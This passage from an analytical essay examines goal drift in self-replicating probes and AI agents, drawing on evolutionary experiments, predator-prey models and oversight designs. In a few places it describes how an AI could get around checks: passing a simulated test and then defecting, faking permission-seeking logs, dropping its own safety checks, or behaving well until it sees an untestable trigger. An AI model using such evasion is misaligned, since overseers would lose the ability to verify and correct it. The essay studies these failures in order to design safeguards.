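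The Eudaimonian goal has no such protection. Probes that lose it multiply just as fast as those that keep it, so *d* is zero and any mutation rate above zero will eventually eliminate it. But at a rate of one in a billion, half the probes would still have the goal after 690 million e-foldings, far more than the 20,000 generations it takes to cross the galaxy.

Frequent errors can also favour a worse design over a better one if the worse design tolerates changes well, which biologists call "survival of the flattest". Harris gives a formula for this effect in designs with several independent features. Suppose there are ten features and a typical mutation moves each a tenth of the way from the best value to one that clearly harms reproduction. By the formula, errors would cut the population's long-run growth factor to 61 percent of the best design's. A second design that tolerates changes ten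 times as large would keep 95 percent of its own maximum. Even if that maximum were 30 percent lower, the second design would outcompete the first, with a growth factor of about 67 percent on the same scale. An encrypted blueprint has no tolerance for changes, so it is competitive only while errors are rare.

### Selection against error correction

Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that selection generally improves copying fidelity. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so lineages that make fewer errors leave more working offspring. In living things, chance and the resources that accuracy requires keep the mutation rate above zero. A language model can reach zero by copying its weight file exactly, and Hintze concludes that a model that reproduces this way can't evolve.

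The resources probes spend on accuracy matter because selection acts only on errors that affect reproduction. Suppose a mutant keeps 11 copies of its blueprint instead of 21. If one stored bit in 1,000 goes wrong between repairs, the mutant makes an error about once in every 2,200 times it copies the blueprint. Even if every error were fatal, it would lose less than 0.05 percent of its offspring. If carrying and maintaining the ten extra copies slows the faithful probes' reproduction by more than that, the mutant multiplies faster. Its descendants then produce further mutants at a far higher rate than the probes' designers allowed for. The first successful mutation might therefore weaken the goal's protection without changing the goal itself.

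Competition does even less to maintain protection for the goal alone. A mutant that stopped protecting the instructions for good lives would have just as many offspring and save a little storage. If Shulman is right about the size of the goal, the saving would be so tiny that selection would take an enormous time to act on it. Designers could prevent this by interleaving the goal with the navigation and manufacturing data in the same error-correcting blocks. A mutant could then weaken the goal's protection only by also weakening the protection of data it needs to reproduce.

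## What evolving molecules, microbes and programs discard

In theory, mutants that save resources by dropping a costly function will replace the lineage that keeps it, given enough generations. Biologists and programmers have watched this happen in test tubes, flasks and computer memory. The replicators in these experiments copy themselves far less accurately than a computer copies a file, so the results are better evidence of what a probe might lose than of how soon it might lose it.

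### Viral RNA in a test tube

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genes are a strand of RNA, a relative of DNA, that carries instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the strand. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put this RNA in a test tube with the ready-made enzyme and building blocks for new strands. The RNA no longer had to infect anything, build a coat or make the enzyme. After 20 minutes the researchers moved 8 percent of the mixture to a fresh tube. They made 74 such transfers, shortening the wait in stages to 5 minutes, which favoured the strands that the enzyme finished copying first.

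After the fourth transfer, or only about 15 doublings if each round just made up for the dilution, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could make working viruses. By the 74th transfer, the strand had lost 83 percent of its length and multiplied 15 times as fast as the original. Its shorter length accounts for a factor of about six, and the enzyme also assembled the new RNA 2.6 times as fast. The strand had kept whatever the enzyme needs to recognize and copy it, which random fragments of the original lack.

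A change in the surroundings can favour a different strand. When Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969) kept one of the four building blocks scarce, a new variant appeared within ten transfers.

### Bacteria that stop making the product

Companies engineer bacteria to make chemicals, and the extra work often slows the bacteria's growth. Filling a 200-cubic-metre tank from one frozen sample takes 60 to 80 cell generations. In *Diverse genetic error modes constrain large-scale bio-based production*, Rugbjerg, Myling-Petersen and colleagues (2018) simulated this growth with *E. coli* that made mevalonic acid, a raw material for medicines, fuels and flavourings. Making the acid slowed growth by 30 percent. In five populations, output began to fall around generation 34 and had stopped by about generation 70, when the bacteria had regained nearly all of their lost growth rate.

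The takeover fits the growth model. From DNA sequences, Rugbjerg and colleagues estimated that about one cell in five million stopped producing per generation, which freed it from a 28 percent handicap. Given those estimates, the formula ln(*s*/*u*)/*s* predicts that non-producers will equal producers after 37 e-foldings, or 53 generations. Output halved after 53 or 54. Some agreement is to be expected, because both estimates come from the same experiment. The formula was less accurate when the researchers added salt to the medium, which cut the handicap to 21 percent. It predicts 76 generations, but output halved after about 66.

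Early tests can miss the problem. Rugbjerg and colleagues calculate that if production slows a cell's growth by 30 percent and the loss rate is one in 10 million, fewer than 3 percent of cells would be non-producers after 37 generations, but 96 percent would be after 60. A fleet that starts with one probe also needs 37 doublings to reach 100 billion. If similar mutants arose, the fleet could look healthy when it finished filling the galaxy and still lose its goal in the next few dozen rounds of replacement.

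Insertion sequences, short stretches of DNA that jump from one place in the genome to another, caused most of the loss, and ordinary copying errors caused almost none. The insertion sequences landed in the first two of the three genes that make the acid. The third gene stayed intact, probably because losing it while the other two still worked would have filled the cell with a toxic intermediate. In a strain without insertion sequences, production held up well for 89 generations, though at a lower level. Protecting the original bacteria only against single-letter errors would therefore have prevented very little of the loss. For an AI agent, the equivalent of an insertion sequence might be an edit to its instructions, which an error-correcting code would preserve.

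### Bacteria that lose their DNA repair

The biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* in 1988, and they have been evolving ever since. Every day, researchers transfer 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows back over about 6.7 generations, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017). Six of the populations lost part of their DNA repair. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) dates the first of these faults to generation 1,250, about six months into the experiment, and the last to generation 34,750, after about 14 years. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that the faults raised mutation rates roughly 100-fold. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* (2022) describes much faster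 cases, four populations in which likely repair faults appeared within 59 to 99 generations.

A cell with faulty repair produces more mutations of every kind, including the occasional very useful one. Lenski's bacteria don't exchange genes, so when descendants with a useful mutation take over, the faulty repair spreads with it. The faulty repair probably spread this way rather than by helping the bacteria directly. Poor copying can therefore spread even if it saves no resources, provided some errors are improvements. A probe whose blueprint makes every mutation fatal would never produce such an improvement.

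Three of the six populations later became more accurate. In one, the fault was an extra repeat of a six-letter sequence in a repair gene. It appeared by generation 2,250, and a mutation that removed it had spread through the population by generation 42,250. Accuracy can also return while the original fault remains. *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator (Mut S) Escherichia coli* (2013) followed a strain with a broken repair gene for 1,500 generations and found variants that mutated at less than a thirty-fifth of its rate.

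A lineage that regains accurate copying doesn't recover the functions it has already lost. Lines with high mutation rates tend to lose unused abilities sooner, such as feeding on nutrients missing from their flasks. A goal that a probe carries for billions of years without acting on it would be vulnerable in the same way. Lenski's bacteria also became more susceptible to antibiotics, apparently as a side effect of mutations that helped them grow rather than through disuse. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* found no significant difference in this change between lines with high and low mutation rates.

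### Tierra's parasites and Avida's sterile programs

In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a computer memory in which small programs copied themselves and competed for space. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions. Random bit flips and copying errors produced mutants. When the memory filled up, the system deleted mainly the oldest programs and those that made many errors.

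Programs with 45 instructions soon appeared. These parasites had lost their own copying code and ran a neighbour's instead, which Tierra allowed. Ray traced one of them to a single flipped bit, which had changed the marker at the start of the copying section into the marker for the end of the program. The program therefore measured its own length as 45 and copied only that much. Parasites could not reproduce without hosts nearby, and some hosts evolved resistance. Other programs became shorter without becoming parasites. One copied itself with 22 instructions, almost six times as fast as Ray's original.

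A parasite can lose even the code for copying itself and still replicate by using its neighbours' code. The same could happen to any safeguard that copies share. If AI agents on one network can all use one another's safety checks, an agent can drop its own without losing anything it needs, so the checks could disappear one agent at a time.

In 2015 Thomas LaBar and colleagues searched three billion random programs in Avida, a later system of the same kind, and found 170 that copied themselves. Most of these could evolve, but a few could not. Ellery and Eiben explain that this can happen when every possible mutation stops a program from copying itself, and they suggest that engineers could design replicators this way. Avida's programs are short enough that researchers can test every single-instruction change. A trillion-bit blueprint would be too long for that, so designers would need a method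 that guarantees this for any mutation, such as encryption.

### Cancer and the size of the fleet

The cells of a human body descend from one fertilized egg, and several restraints control when they divide. Cancer develops when a line of cells loses enough of these restraints, usually through several mutations. If three restraints each failed once in a million divisions, and all had to fail in the same division, the chance would be one in 10<sup>18</sup>. But if losing the first restraint already lets a cell multiply, its line may grow to a million cells, and one of them will probably lose the second. Designers who give a probe several stop circuits should therefore make sure that losing one gives the probe no advantage while the others still work.

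Elephants have dozens of times as many cells as people, but they don't get dozens of times as much cancer. One likely reason is that they have about 20 copies of the gene for p53, a protein that makes damaged cells stop dividing or kill themselves. Larger species seem to get somewhat more cancer than smaller ones, but far less than their cell numbers would suggest. Many human cells can divide only a limited number of times, because the caps on their chromosomes shorten with each division. Ellery and Eiben propose a similar limit on generations for replicators. Most cancers get around the limit by rebuilding the caps, so a probe's generation counter would need protection against being reset.

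Wiley uses cancer to argue that a galaxy-wide fleet would be fairly safe. A human body undergoes about 10<sup>16</sup> cell divisions in a lifetime, while filling the galaxy takes only about 10<sup>11</sup> probe replications. Wiley concludes that even without better engineering, the fleet's risk of a cancerous mutant should be about 1/100,000 of one person's. About two in five Americans develop cancer in their lifetime, so the fleet's risk would be about four in a million.

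That figure covers only the first wave. If the probes keep replacing themselves for a billion years, they could make 10<sup>16</sup> copies too, and Wiley's advantage would disappear. The comparison also assumes that a probe replication is no more dangerous than a cell division, which is doubtful. Many of the body's divisions produce blood cells or gut lining that soon die, along with any mutations. Immune cells can also destroy an abnormal cell, whereas a mutant probe may be light-years from any other machine.

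Copying accuracy is a much better reason for confidence. A human cell makes about one error each time it copies its six billion letters of DNA, so a body accumulates around 10<sup>16</sup> errors in a lifetime. If a fleet made 10<sup>16</sup> copies of a trillion-bit blueprint, with a vote among 21 stored copies each time, there would be three or four wrong bits in total, on average. With 23 stored copies, there would be about a 1 percent chance of even one. These figures assume that errors are independent, and they don't cover construction errors or learned drift. Even so, the speed of change in bacteria and tumours is a poor guide to how fast probes would change. Any replicator with heritable variation should tend to lose traits that use resources without helping it replicate, but the rate at which variation arises depends on the design.

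### Making a value necessary for replication

The acid-making bacteria could reproduce without making the acid, so biologists have tried to make such products necessary for survival. In one test, Rugbjerg and colleagues moved a gene that *E. coli* needs for growth to the end of the DNA that makes mevalonic acid, so that the cell reads them together. An insertion that interrupts the reading should then harm the cell. This helped only a little, because a different insertion sequence spread instead, as did small errors that disabled the acid-making enzymes without interrupting the reading.

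Menuhin-Gruman, Arbel-Groissman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-directed gene fusing prolongs the evolutionary half-life of synthetic gene circuits*, made a tighter link in yeast by joining the gene for human proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, to an essential gene, with a weak stop signal between them. The cell mostly makes proinsulin alone and only occasionally makes the joined protein, in amounts barely sufficient for survival. Almost any mutation that reduces output therefore leaves the cell with too little of the essential protein to survive. Output fell by 15 percent in 50 days with the stop signal and by 85 percent without it, because the cell then made far more of the joined protein than it needed.

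A third method makes growth depend on the product. Enrico Bena, Grob and colleagues (2018), in *Commentary: Synthetic Addiction Extends the Productive Life Time of Engineered Escherichia coli Populations*, describe bacteria that Rugbjerg and co-workers engineered so that two essential genes work only when the cell detects mevalonic acid. *Balancing Cell Growth and Product Synthesis for Efficient Microbial Cell Factories* (2025) reports that production stayed high for 95 generations, while bacteria without this link stopped producing. Rugbjerg and Olsson (2020), in *The future of self-selecting and stable fermentations*, list similar designs, including a yeast that can make the nutrient leucine only while it makes naringenin, a plant compound.

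| Product | What the link ties to it | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mevalonic acid | An essential gene read along with the pathway | Output halves in 53 generations | Output halves in 63 generations |
| Mevalonic acid | Two essential genes that respond to the acid | Output stops within 95 generations | Output still high after 95 generations |
| Naringenin | A gene for making leucine | Stable for about 200 generations | Stable for 320 generations |
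| Proinsulin | An essential gene joined to the product's gene | Output falls 93 percent in 30 days | Output falls 15 percent in 50 days |

These links have drawbacks. The bacteria that depended on mevalonic acid grew more slowly than the others, though they ultimately made more of it. Rugbjerg and Olsson warn that non-producers might live on leucine leaking from their neighbours, as Tierra's parasites lived off other programs, although nobody had observed this. Each link also has to suit one particular product. In *Model-guided gene circuit design for engineering genetically stable cell populations*, Sechkar and Steel (2025) model a more general controller that slows the growth of mutants whichever engineered gene they have lost. *Applications of synthetic biology in biomedicine* (2026) still calls the instability of engineered genes the field's "most stubborn technical bottleneck".

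The Eudaimonians could similarly encrypt each probe's manufacturing data, using the hash of its instructions about good lives as the key. A probe that lost or altered the instructions could then no longer build anything. This would take almost no extra resources, but it would protect only the text of the instructions. A mutant could keep them as a password and never act on them, just as some of the bacteria kept reading the acid-making genes after the enzymes had stopped working.

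The pursuit of the goal would be protected only if replication depended on what a probe does. The Eudaimonians would fall too far behind if they created good lives during the race, but simulating the end of the race before each launch would slow them less. This test would catch mutants that had simply lost the ability to stop expanding, but a probe that could recognize the simulation might pass and then keep expanding.

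The link is easier to make for AI agents if people decide which ones to copy. A company could copy only the office assistants whose logs show that they asked before deleting files. But this would favour any assistant with such logs, including one that always asks but deletes the files whatever the answer.

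## Mutant probes in models of the galaxy

Nobody can experiment on self-replicating probes yet, but a few scientists have modelled fleets in which some probes mutate. They were trying to resolve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations when a single fleet of such probes could have filled the galaxy long ago. Mutation was suggested as a possible reason why the probes are missing.

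### Sagan and Newman against Tipler

Tipler concluded in 1980 that we see no probes because nobody else exists to build them. Some early replies raised the possibility of goal drift. According to the newsletter Science Frontiers, letters in *Physics Today* in 1982 warned that radiation in space might alter a probe's programs enough to change its objectives.

According to Wiley's summary, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that a wise civilization would never build self-replicating probes, because a mutation might lead the probes to wipe out their makers' home world, or to break every limit on their reproduction and turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. A lack of probes therefore wouldn't imply a lack of civilizations. The figure of 10<sup>47</sup> probes after 150 generations comes from this argument, and the probes would then start to cannibalize one another, according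 to Ellery. Centauri Dreams points out that Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of replication than Tipler did.

Their explanation requires every civilization to hold back. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that civilizations rarely act as one, and that a few people with good enough technology could launch a fleet illegally.

Tipler conceded the danger of mutation in his 1980 paper and relied on built-in restrictions to prevent it. Wiley adds that a probe from an advanced civilization would be at least as intelligent as a human, so it should notice if one of its offspring was dangerously abnormal. Wiley also argues that if it is impossible to imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans becoming a galactic cancer as they explored, nobody should expect it of probes either.

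The test offers some reassurance about probes that devour everything, but not about goal drift. Wise humans who travelled for a million years would probably change their minds about many things, and a parent probe that had changed in the same way would see nothing wrong with its offspring.

### Predators that can't catch their prey

In 2005 the astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested another reason for the missing probes. Some mutants might eat other probes and keep their numbers down. Forgan considers this plausible because cannibalizing a probe is likely to take less energy than building one from raw rock. In an extended version of the idea, a food web of probes stops exploring and stays in one region of the galaxy, where the probes chase and eat one another.

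Wiley replies that predators on Earth control their prey only because they can catch them. Probes could meet only at stars, since a probe can't easily chase down another between stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The faithful probes spread outward in all directions at top speed and stop only to replicate, and predators have to make the same stops. If the first predator appears at the eastern edge of the fleet, 10,000 light-years from the home world, the western edge is 20,000 light-years away from it. If both kinds of probe advance equally fast, that gap stays the same until the faithful probes reach the edge of the galaxy.

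Predators might advance faster, because they start with finished parts. In Kowald's calculations, a perfect probe flies for 500 years and builds for 500 years for every 5 light-years it advances. If predators built in 400 years, they would need 36 million years to close the gap. By then the western edge would have moved another 180,000 light-years, more than the width of the galaxy.

Wiley concedes that predators could leave a "predator shadow", a region beyond the place where they first appeared that no faithful probe ever reaches. The shadow should be narrow if predators and faithful probes travel equally fast. For any star that isn't directly behind that place, the straight route from the home world is shorter than the route through it, so faithful probes get there first. Wiley also allows that enough separate mutations around the home world could enclose the fleet, but thinks that many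 mutations are very unlikely. Fleets from other civilizations might also reach the regions that this fleet misses.

The pursuit argument makes a convincing case that faithful probes would reach the far side of the galaxy, but it doesn't show that they would survive there. In the example with equal speeds, the predators reach the western edge only 4 million years after the first faithful probes. Wiley accepts that perfectly lethal predators would eventually wipe out defenceless prey in a finite galaxy, though there is no particular reason to assume probes would be defenceless.

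### Forgan's network of stars

Forgan modelled predators and prey that live around the same stars. The model has 500 stars, in a ring between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the centre of the galaxy, and a network of routes that connects them. At each star the numbers follow a version of the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey:

d*R*/d*t* = *b*<sub>R</sub>*R*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *d*<sub>R</sub>*RP* − *O*<sub>R</sub> + *I*<sub>R</sub>

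d*P*/d*t* = *b*<sub>P</sub>*PR* − *d*<sub>P</sub>*P* − *O*<sub>P</sub> + *I*<sub>P</sub>

*R* is the number of faithful probes at the star and *P* the number of predators, both in thousands, and *t* is time in millions of years. The other terms are:

- *b*<sub>R</sub>*R*(1 − *R*/*K*), the growth of the faithful probes, which slows as they approach *K*, the number that the star's resources can support
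- *d*<sub>R</sub>*RP*, the faithful probes that predators eat
- *b*<sub>P</sub>*PR*, the new predators that result from this eating
- *d*<sub>P</sub>*P*, the predators that break down
- *O* and *I*, the probes of each kind that leave for neighbouring stars and arrive from them

With no limit on resources, the two populations at a single star rise and fall in a cycle of 8.6 million years. Predators multiply until they have eaten most of the prey, then starve, and the prey recover. With a limit of 20,000 faithful probes, the swings die away. Ignoring travel between stars, the two populations balance when

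*R* = *d*<sub>P</sub>/*b*<sub>P</sub> and *P* = (*b*<sub>R</sub>/*d*<sub>R</sub>)(1 − *R*/*K*)

Forgan sets *b*<sub>R</sub> at 0.6, *d*<sub>R</sub> at 1.333, and *b*<sub>P</sub> and *d*<sub>P</sub> at 1. Each star then ends up with 1,000 faithful probes and about 430 predators. Although the predators have cut the faithful population to a twentieth of what the star could support, many faithful probes remain around every star.

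The result holds under many changes to the model. When probes left their stars a million times less often, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but the final numbers were very similar. When growth rates differed from star to star, the totals kept oscillating, though many faithful probes remained. Forgan therefore rejects predators as a solution to the Fermi paradox, and told Universe Today that the number of probes stayed high however "hungry" the predators were.

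### Predators that can also mine

Foxes can't live on grass, so they starve when the rabbits run out. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, point out that a mutant probe could probably still mine asteroids like any other probe. It would take a very specific mutation to make a probe eat other probes and nothing else. With *x* faithful probes and *y* mutants, their equations are:

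d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = *δxy* − *γy* + *Ay* + *Bx*

The terms are:

- *αx*, the growth of the faithful probes from ordinary resources
- *βxy*, the faithful probes that mutants eat
- *Bx*, the faithful probes that turn into mutants
- *δxy*, the new mutants that result from eating faithful probes
- *γy*, the mutants that break down
- *Ay*, the new mutants built from ordinary resources

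The term *Ay* reverses Forgan's result. If *A* is greater than *γ*, mutants multiply even when they have no probes to eat, so their number never falls. It eventually passes (*α* − *B*)/*β*, after which faithful probes disappear faster than they can copy themselves and dwindle towards zero. The outcome is the same without continuing mutation (*B* = 0) if a single past mutation produced the first predators.

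In their main example, Chen and colleagues set *α* at 1, *β* at 0.5, *γ* at 0.2, *δ* at 0.1 and *B* at 0.01. The table shows the outcomes of their equations for different values of *A*. The units are arbitrary.

| Mutants' growth from ordinary resources (*A*) | Faithful probes in the long run | Mutants in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.98 |
| 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.98 |
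| 0.95 (the main example) | 0 | Unlimited growth |

The mutants in the main example take over by eating other probes, even though their net growth rate from mining is 0.75, compared with 1 for the faithful probes. If they didn't eat other probes, competition would limit them to about one for every 24 faithful ones.

The extinction depends on unlimited growth. If scarce resources kept the number of mutants below (*α* − *B*)/*β*, faithful probes with room to grow could replace their losses. Makers could raise that threshold by designing probes that are hard to eat, which lowers *β*.

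### Counting probes instead of goals

Chen and colleagues conclude that mutation can't explain the missing probes, because mutants would fill the galaxy about as fast as the originals would have. They call this growth "the wanted behavior for SRPs" (self-replicating probes). It would suit makers who only wanted many probes, but it would be a total failure for the Eudaimonians, because none of the descendants filling the galaxy would be faithful.

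Papers on the Fermi paradox seldom make this distinction, because they address whether anyone on Earth should expect to see probes of any kind. Ellery likewise says that predator and prey populations would oscillate instead of dying out, so the paradox remains. The balance between predators and prey in Forgan's model looks better for the probes' makers, but about 30 percent of the probes are predators.

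The models also leave out the mutants that most threaten the Eudaimonians. A probe that lost its instructions about good lives but left other probes alone would count as faithful in both sets of equations.

### Where the mutants come from

Neither model derives mutation from an error rate. Forgan puts 1,000 predators next to 1,800 faithful probes at the first star, and no more arise by mutation. In the main example of Chen and colleagues, *B* is a constant, at a value where about 1 percent of faithful probes turn into predators in the time the population takes to grow by a factor of *e*. By comparison, a vote among 21 stored copies of a trillion-bit blueprint leaves an average of 3.5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> wrong bits per copying. That is about 30 trillion times lower than 1 percent, and only a small fraction of wrong bits would produce a working predator.

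The equations lead to the same outcome when *B* is zero, so the important question is whether a first predator ever appears. If errors were independent and the blueprint had that much protection, 100 billion replications would almost certainly not produce one, but shared faults could. Chen and colleagues also note that a probe might mutate at times other than replication, so *B* could include learned drift. A rate of 1 percent would not be unreasonably high for learned drift, given how readily some AI agents drift.

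Wiley considers how likely mutation is by comparing it with cancer. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, argues that error correction can prevent predatory probes altogether, and that they would be unlikely anyway because probes could fill the galaxy in 24 generations. If each probe makes two copies per generation and keeps going, the total after 24 generations is 424 billion.

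With so few generations, a complicated predator would have little time to evolve step by step. But a probe might become a predator in one step, by losing its ability to recognize other probes, and the chance of that depends on the total number of copies. Filling the galaxy in 24 generations would also require very long flights, since even a fleet that started at the centre would have to advance about 2,000 light-years per generation to reach the edge. And worn-out probes would still need replacing once the galaxy was full.

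### The self-destruct warning

Chen and colleagues advise against a safeguard that would make a new probe self-destruct if it differed too much from the original, much as a damaged cell kills itself. They assume that every probe has some way to tell other probes from raw material, and that a mutant becomes a predator when this self-recognition fails. If self-recognition also controls whether a probe may gather resources, a single mutation could affect both, and the probe might stop mining asteroids but start eating other probes.

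In their equations, this is a mutant with an *A* of zero. The total number of probes would then oscillate or level off instead of growing exponentially. Chen and colleagues therefore prefer to omit the self-destruct code and keep self-recognition separate from gathering resources. Any predators that arose by chance could then probably mine as well, and would spread through the galaxy.

Chen and colleagues are right that linking two functions allows one fault to damage both, although they don't estimate how often this would create a predator. Their advice makes sense only if the aim is to have as many probes as possible, whatever their goals. The table shows that faithful probes survive alongside predators that can't mine, but die out when the predators can. Makers who care about their own goals should therefore prefer predators that can't mine, the outcome Chen and colleagues want to avoid.

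Even a self-destruct code that might not stop every mutant at once could save the faithful lineage by raising the mutants' death rate, *γ*. In the main example, if *γ* rose from 0.2 to 2, the faithful probes would no longer go extinct but would settle at about five for every mutant. Chen and colleagues also work out an extreme case, with *A* at zero and *γ* at 5,000, in which the populations settle at about 47,600 faithful probes and two mutants.

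Designers could avoid most of the danger by keeping the self-destruct code separate from the system that recognizes other probes. For example, a new probe could check the hash of its own blueprint before starting work, and shut down if the hash didn't match. This check would not catch a construction error in the recognition system, or a probe that learned to treat other probes as raw material.

### What an empty sky can show

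The lack of visible probes would be evidence of goal drift only if drift made probes harder to see, which is unclear. Sagan and Newman expected mutants to consume the galaxy, which should make them conspicuous. Chyba and Hand expected predators to make probes scarcer, while Chen and colleagues expect about as many probes as there would be without mutation.

An empty sky could also have many causes unrelated to drift. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that nobody ever sent probes this way, and that if somebody did, people would have missed faithful probes 50 percent of the time and drifted ones 60 percent of the time. The chance of seeing nothing is then 95 percent if goals last and 96 percent if they drift. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should end up only 50.3 percent confident that goals drift.

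The silence could also have causes other than goal drift. Kowald's probes stop because construction errors accumulate over generations, even though their stored orders never change. A reader of Centauri Dreams imagined a cautious civilization that sends out hunters to destroy self-replicating probes before they can mutate, so even probes whose goals never drifted might be gone. If Sagan and Newman were right that civilizations refuse to build such probes, the silence would result from fear of drift rather than drift itself.

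Searches so far have also ruled out very little. They cover less than a century, as Forgan observes, while the populations in the model change over millions of years. Cameras have mapped the Moon at half-metre resolution without revealing any alien object, but Ellery cites an estimate that finding human-sized objects on some 10,000 candidate asteroids would require 10-centimetre resolution. Traces of asteroid mining could be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes. Robert Freitas argued in 1983, in a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, that the observations exclude, at most, civilizations with "rapacious, cancer-like" technology.

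Even finding a probe might not settle whether goals last. Nobody on Earth could tell whether it was still following its makers' orders unless it carried a trustworthy record of them.

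## Keeping distant copies in line

Suppose that a colony 1,000 light-years from home begins to pursue a different goal. By premise 7, the faithful lineage can still contain it. But telescopes at home would not show the change for 1,000 years. A radio order to stop would take another 1,000 years to arrive, and would work only if the colony still obeyed orders. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 10,000 years, arriving 11,000 years after the change. If mutant probes double in number every 1,000 years, one mutant would have become about 2,000 by then. Ships from a faithful neighbour 5 light-years away could arrive within 55 years of the change, probably before the mutant had finished its first copy.

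*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies to the philosopher Torres, who had argued that space colonies would grow apart and fight endlessly. It treats communication delays of minutes or hours within the solar system as trivial, and compares delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those in ancient empires. It argues that only delays of millennia or more, as in a galaxy-wide civilization, would have at least some of the effects Torres fears.

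### Obeying a central interpreter

*AGI and Lock-in* describes two ways for an institution to check its members. The checkers can understand the goal themselves and compare each member's goals with it. Or a central body can interpret the goal, and the checkers only have to confirm that members intend to do what that body wants. The paper tentatively favours a central body for very complex goals. The institution can then put great effort into a single interpretation, and members can ask for a ruling on unforeseen cases.

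A Eudaimonian colony 1,000 light-years from home would wait 2,000 years for a ruling on any question it sent back. If it found creatures that might or might not count as people, it would have to leave them alone for that long or decide for itself. It would have to make many such decisions, so it needs its own understanding of the goal. Central rulings suit a civilization that stays within a few light-years of home. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that spreading that far would be enough to survive the end of the Earth.

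If the central body drifts, every obedient colony will follow it. The report suggests having several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling. This protects against one interpreter going wrong, but not against an argument that misleads them all.

### Supervisors that travel with the colony

A colony can also carry its own supervisors. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes hierarchies in which systems that have changed little watch over systems with more experience. A supervisor has to be able to recognize a catastrophic action and stop it, but it doesn't have to be as good at the work as the system it watches.

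Supervisors can also test a system by simulating a crisis. If they are at least as capable as the system, they should know about any clue that would reveal the test. But they can't simulate every situation. Some very large numbers, for example, are extremely hard to factor, but the factors are easy to check by multiplying. A system could therefore behave well until someone showed it the factors of such a number, and no test could include them. A colony's experience over thousands of years might also take too much computing power to simulate. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests supervising the system directly whenever it receives an input that nobody could have tested, or reading its goals from its internal calculations.

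According to a guess in the report, a human-level AI might need 50 days to understand 50,000 of a model's weights. At that rate, a million copies of the AI would need two months to understand a model with 60 billion weights. A developed colony might have the resources for this, but a lone probe probably wouldn't.

The supervisors may drift too, because they have to learn some of what the other systems have learned. *AGI and Lock-in* relies on at least a few supervisors not drifting, so that they can raise the alarm and have both groups reset. The institution could limit the supervisors' exposure by having each one examine only a small part of a mind. It could also have them check for changed goals without following the reasoning that changed them. These safeguards fail if the colony's founder had already drifted and built every supervisor with the same changed goals.

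### Neighbours that inspect one another

Probes from different parents are less likely to share a fault. Suppose five probes settle at each star, each from a different parent and each with an independent 1 percent chance of having drifted. The chance that a majority have drifted is about one in 100,000. If one parent built all five, and there is a 1 percent chance that it passed its own drift on to them, the chance of a drifted majority is 1 percent.

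Such groups can work without help from home, so they suit long distances better than central rulings. However, several probes have to travel to every star, and they have to inspect one another's hardware, since a faulty chip can produce a signed but false report about its software. All five may also learn the same wrong lesson from operating around the same star. Exchanging inspectors with groups at nearby stars would help, though each exchange takes decades.

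Colonies that have been apart for a long time may disagree even if none has drifted, because they have found different ways to pursue the same goal. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that all colonies carry the same procedure for settling such differences. For instance, they might agree to wake an archived copy of the original and accept its verdict. Error correction can preserve the procedure, but a colony whose goal has drifted may refuse to follow it.

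### How quickly neighbours must remove mutants

In the growth model, mutants that multiply faster by a fraction *s* eventually outnumber the faithful copies. Suppose that neighbours remove a fraction *d* of the mutants in each e-folding. The ratio of mutants to faithful copies then rises without limit only if *s* + *u* is greater than *d*. Since the mutation rate *u* is normally tiny, a mutant lineage spreads only if

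*s* > *d*

If *d* is larger than *s*, the ratio of mutants to faithful copies settles at about *u*/(*d* − *s*). With an advantage of 1 percent, a mutation rate of one in a billion and a removal rate of 2 percent, there would be one mutant for every 10 million faithful copies. At a removal rate of 0.5 percent, the mutants would still catch up, but after about 3,100 e-foldings, compared with 1,600 without removal.

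Delay makes a high removal rate hard to achieve. Suppose ships destroy every mutant *T* e-foldings after its construction. In a growing population most mutants are young, so the ships are always dealing with an older and much smaller generation. If the mutants are just keeping pace with the faithful copies, the removal rate is (1 + *s*)*e*<sup>−*T*</sup>. Setting this equal to *s* gives the longest delay that still contains the mutants:

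*T* = ln(1 + 1/*s*)

The table assumes that faithful probes double every 1,000 years and that ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light.

| Mutants' advantage *s* | Longest delay in e-foldings | Longest delay in years | Greatest distance to a faithful base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 10,000 | 910 light-years |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 6,700 | 610 light-years |
| 0.11 | 2.3 | 3,300 | 300 light-years |
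| 1 | 0.7 | 1,000 | 90 light-years |

These distances are optimistic, because they hold only if the base spots each mutant as soon as its light arrives, sends ships at once and always wins. Even so, the home world could not police a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. Every star would need a faithful base within a few hundred light-years.

The task is easier once the galaxy is full and probes only replace worn-out ones. The same formula then applies, with lifetimes in place of e-foldings. If probes last 10,000 years, a base could be up to 4,200 light-years away and still contain the spread of mutants with a 1 percent advantage.

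### Copies that stop policing

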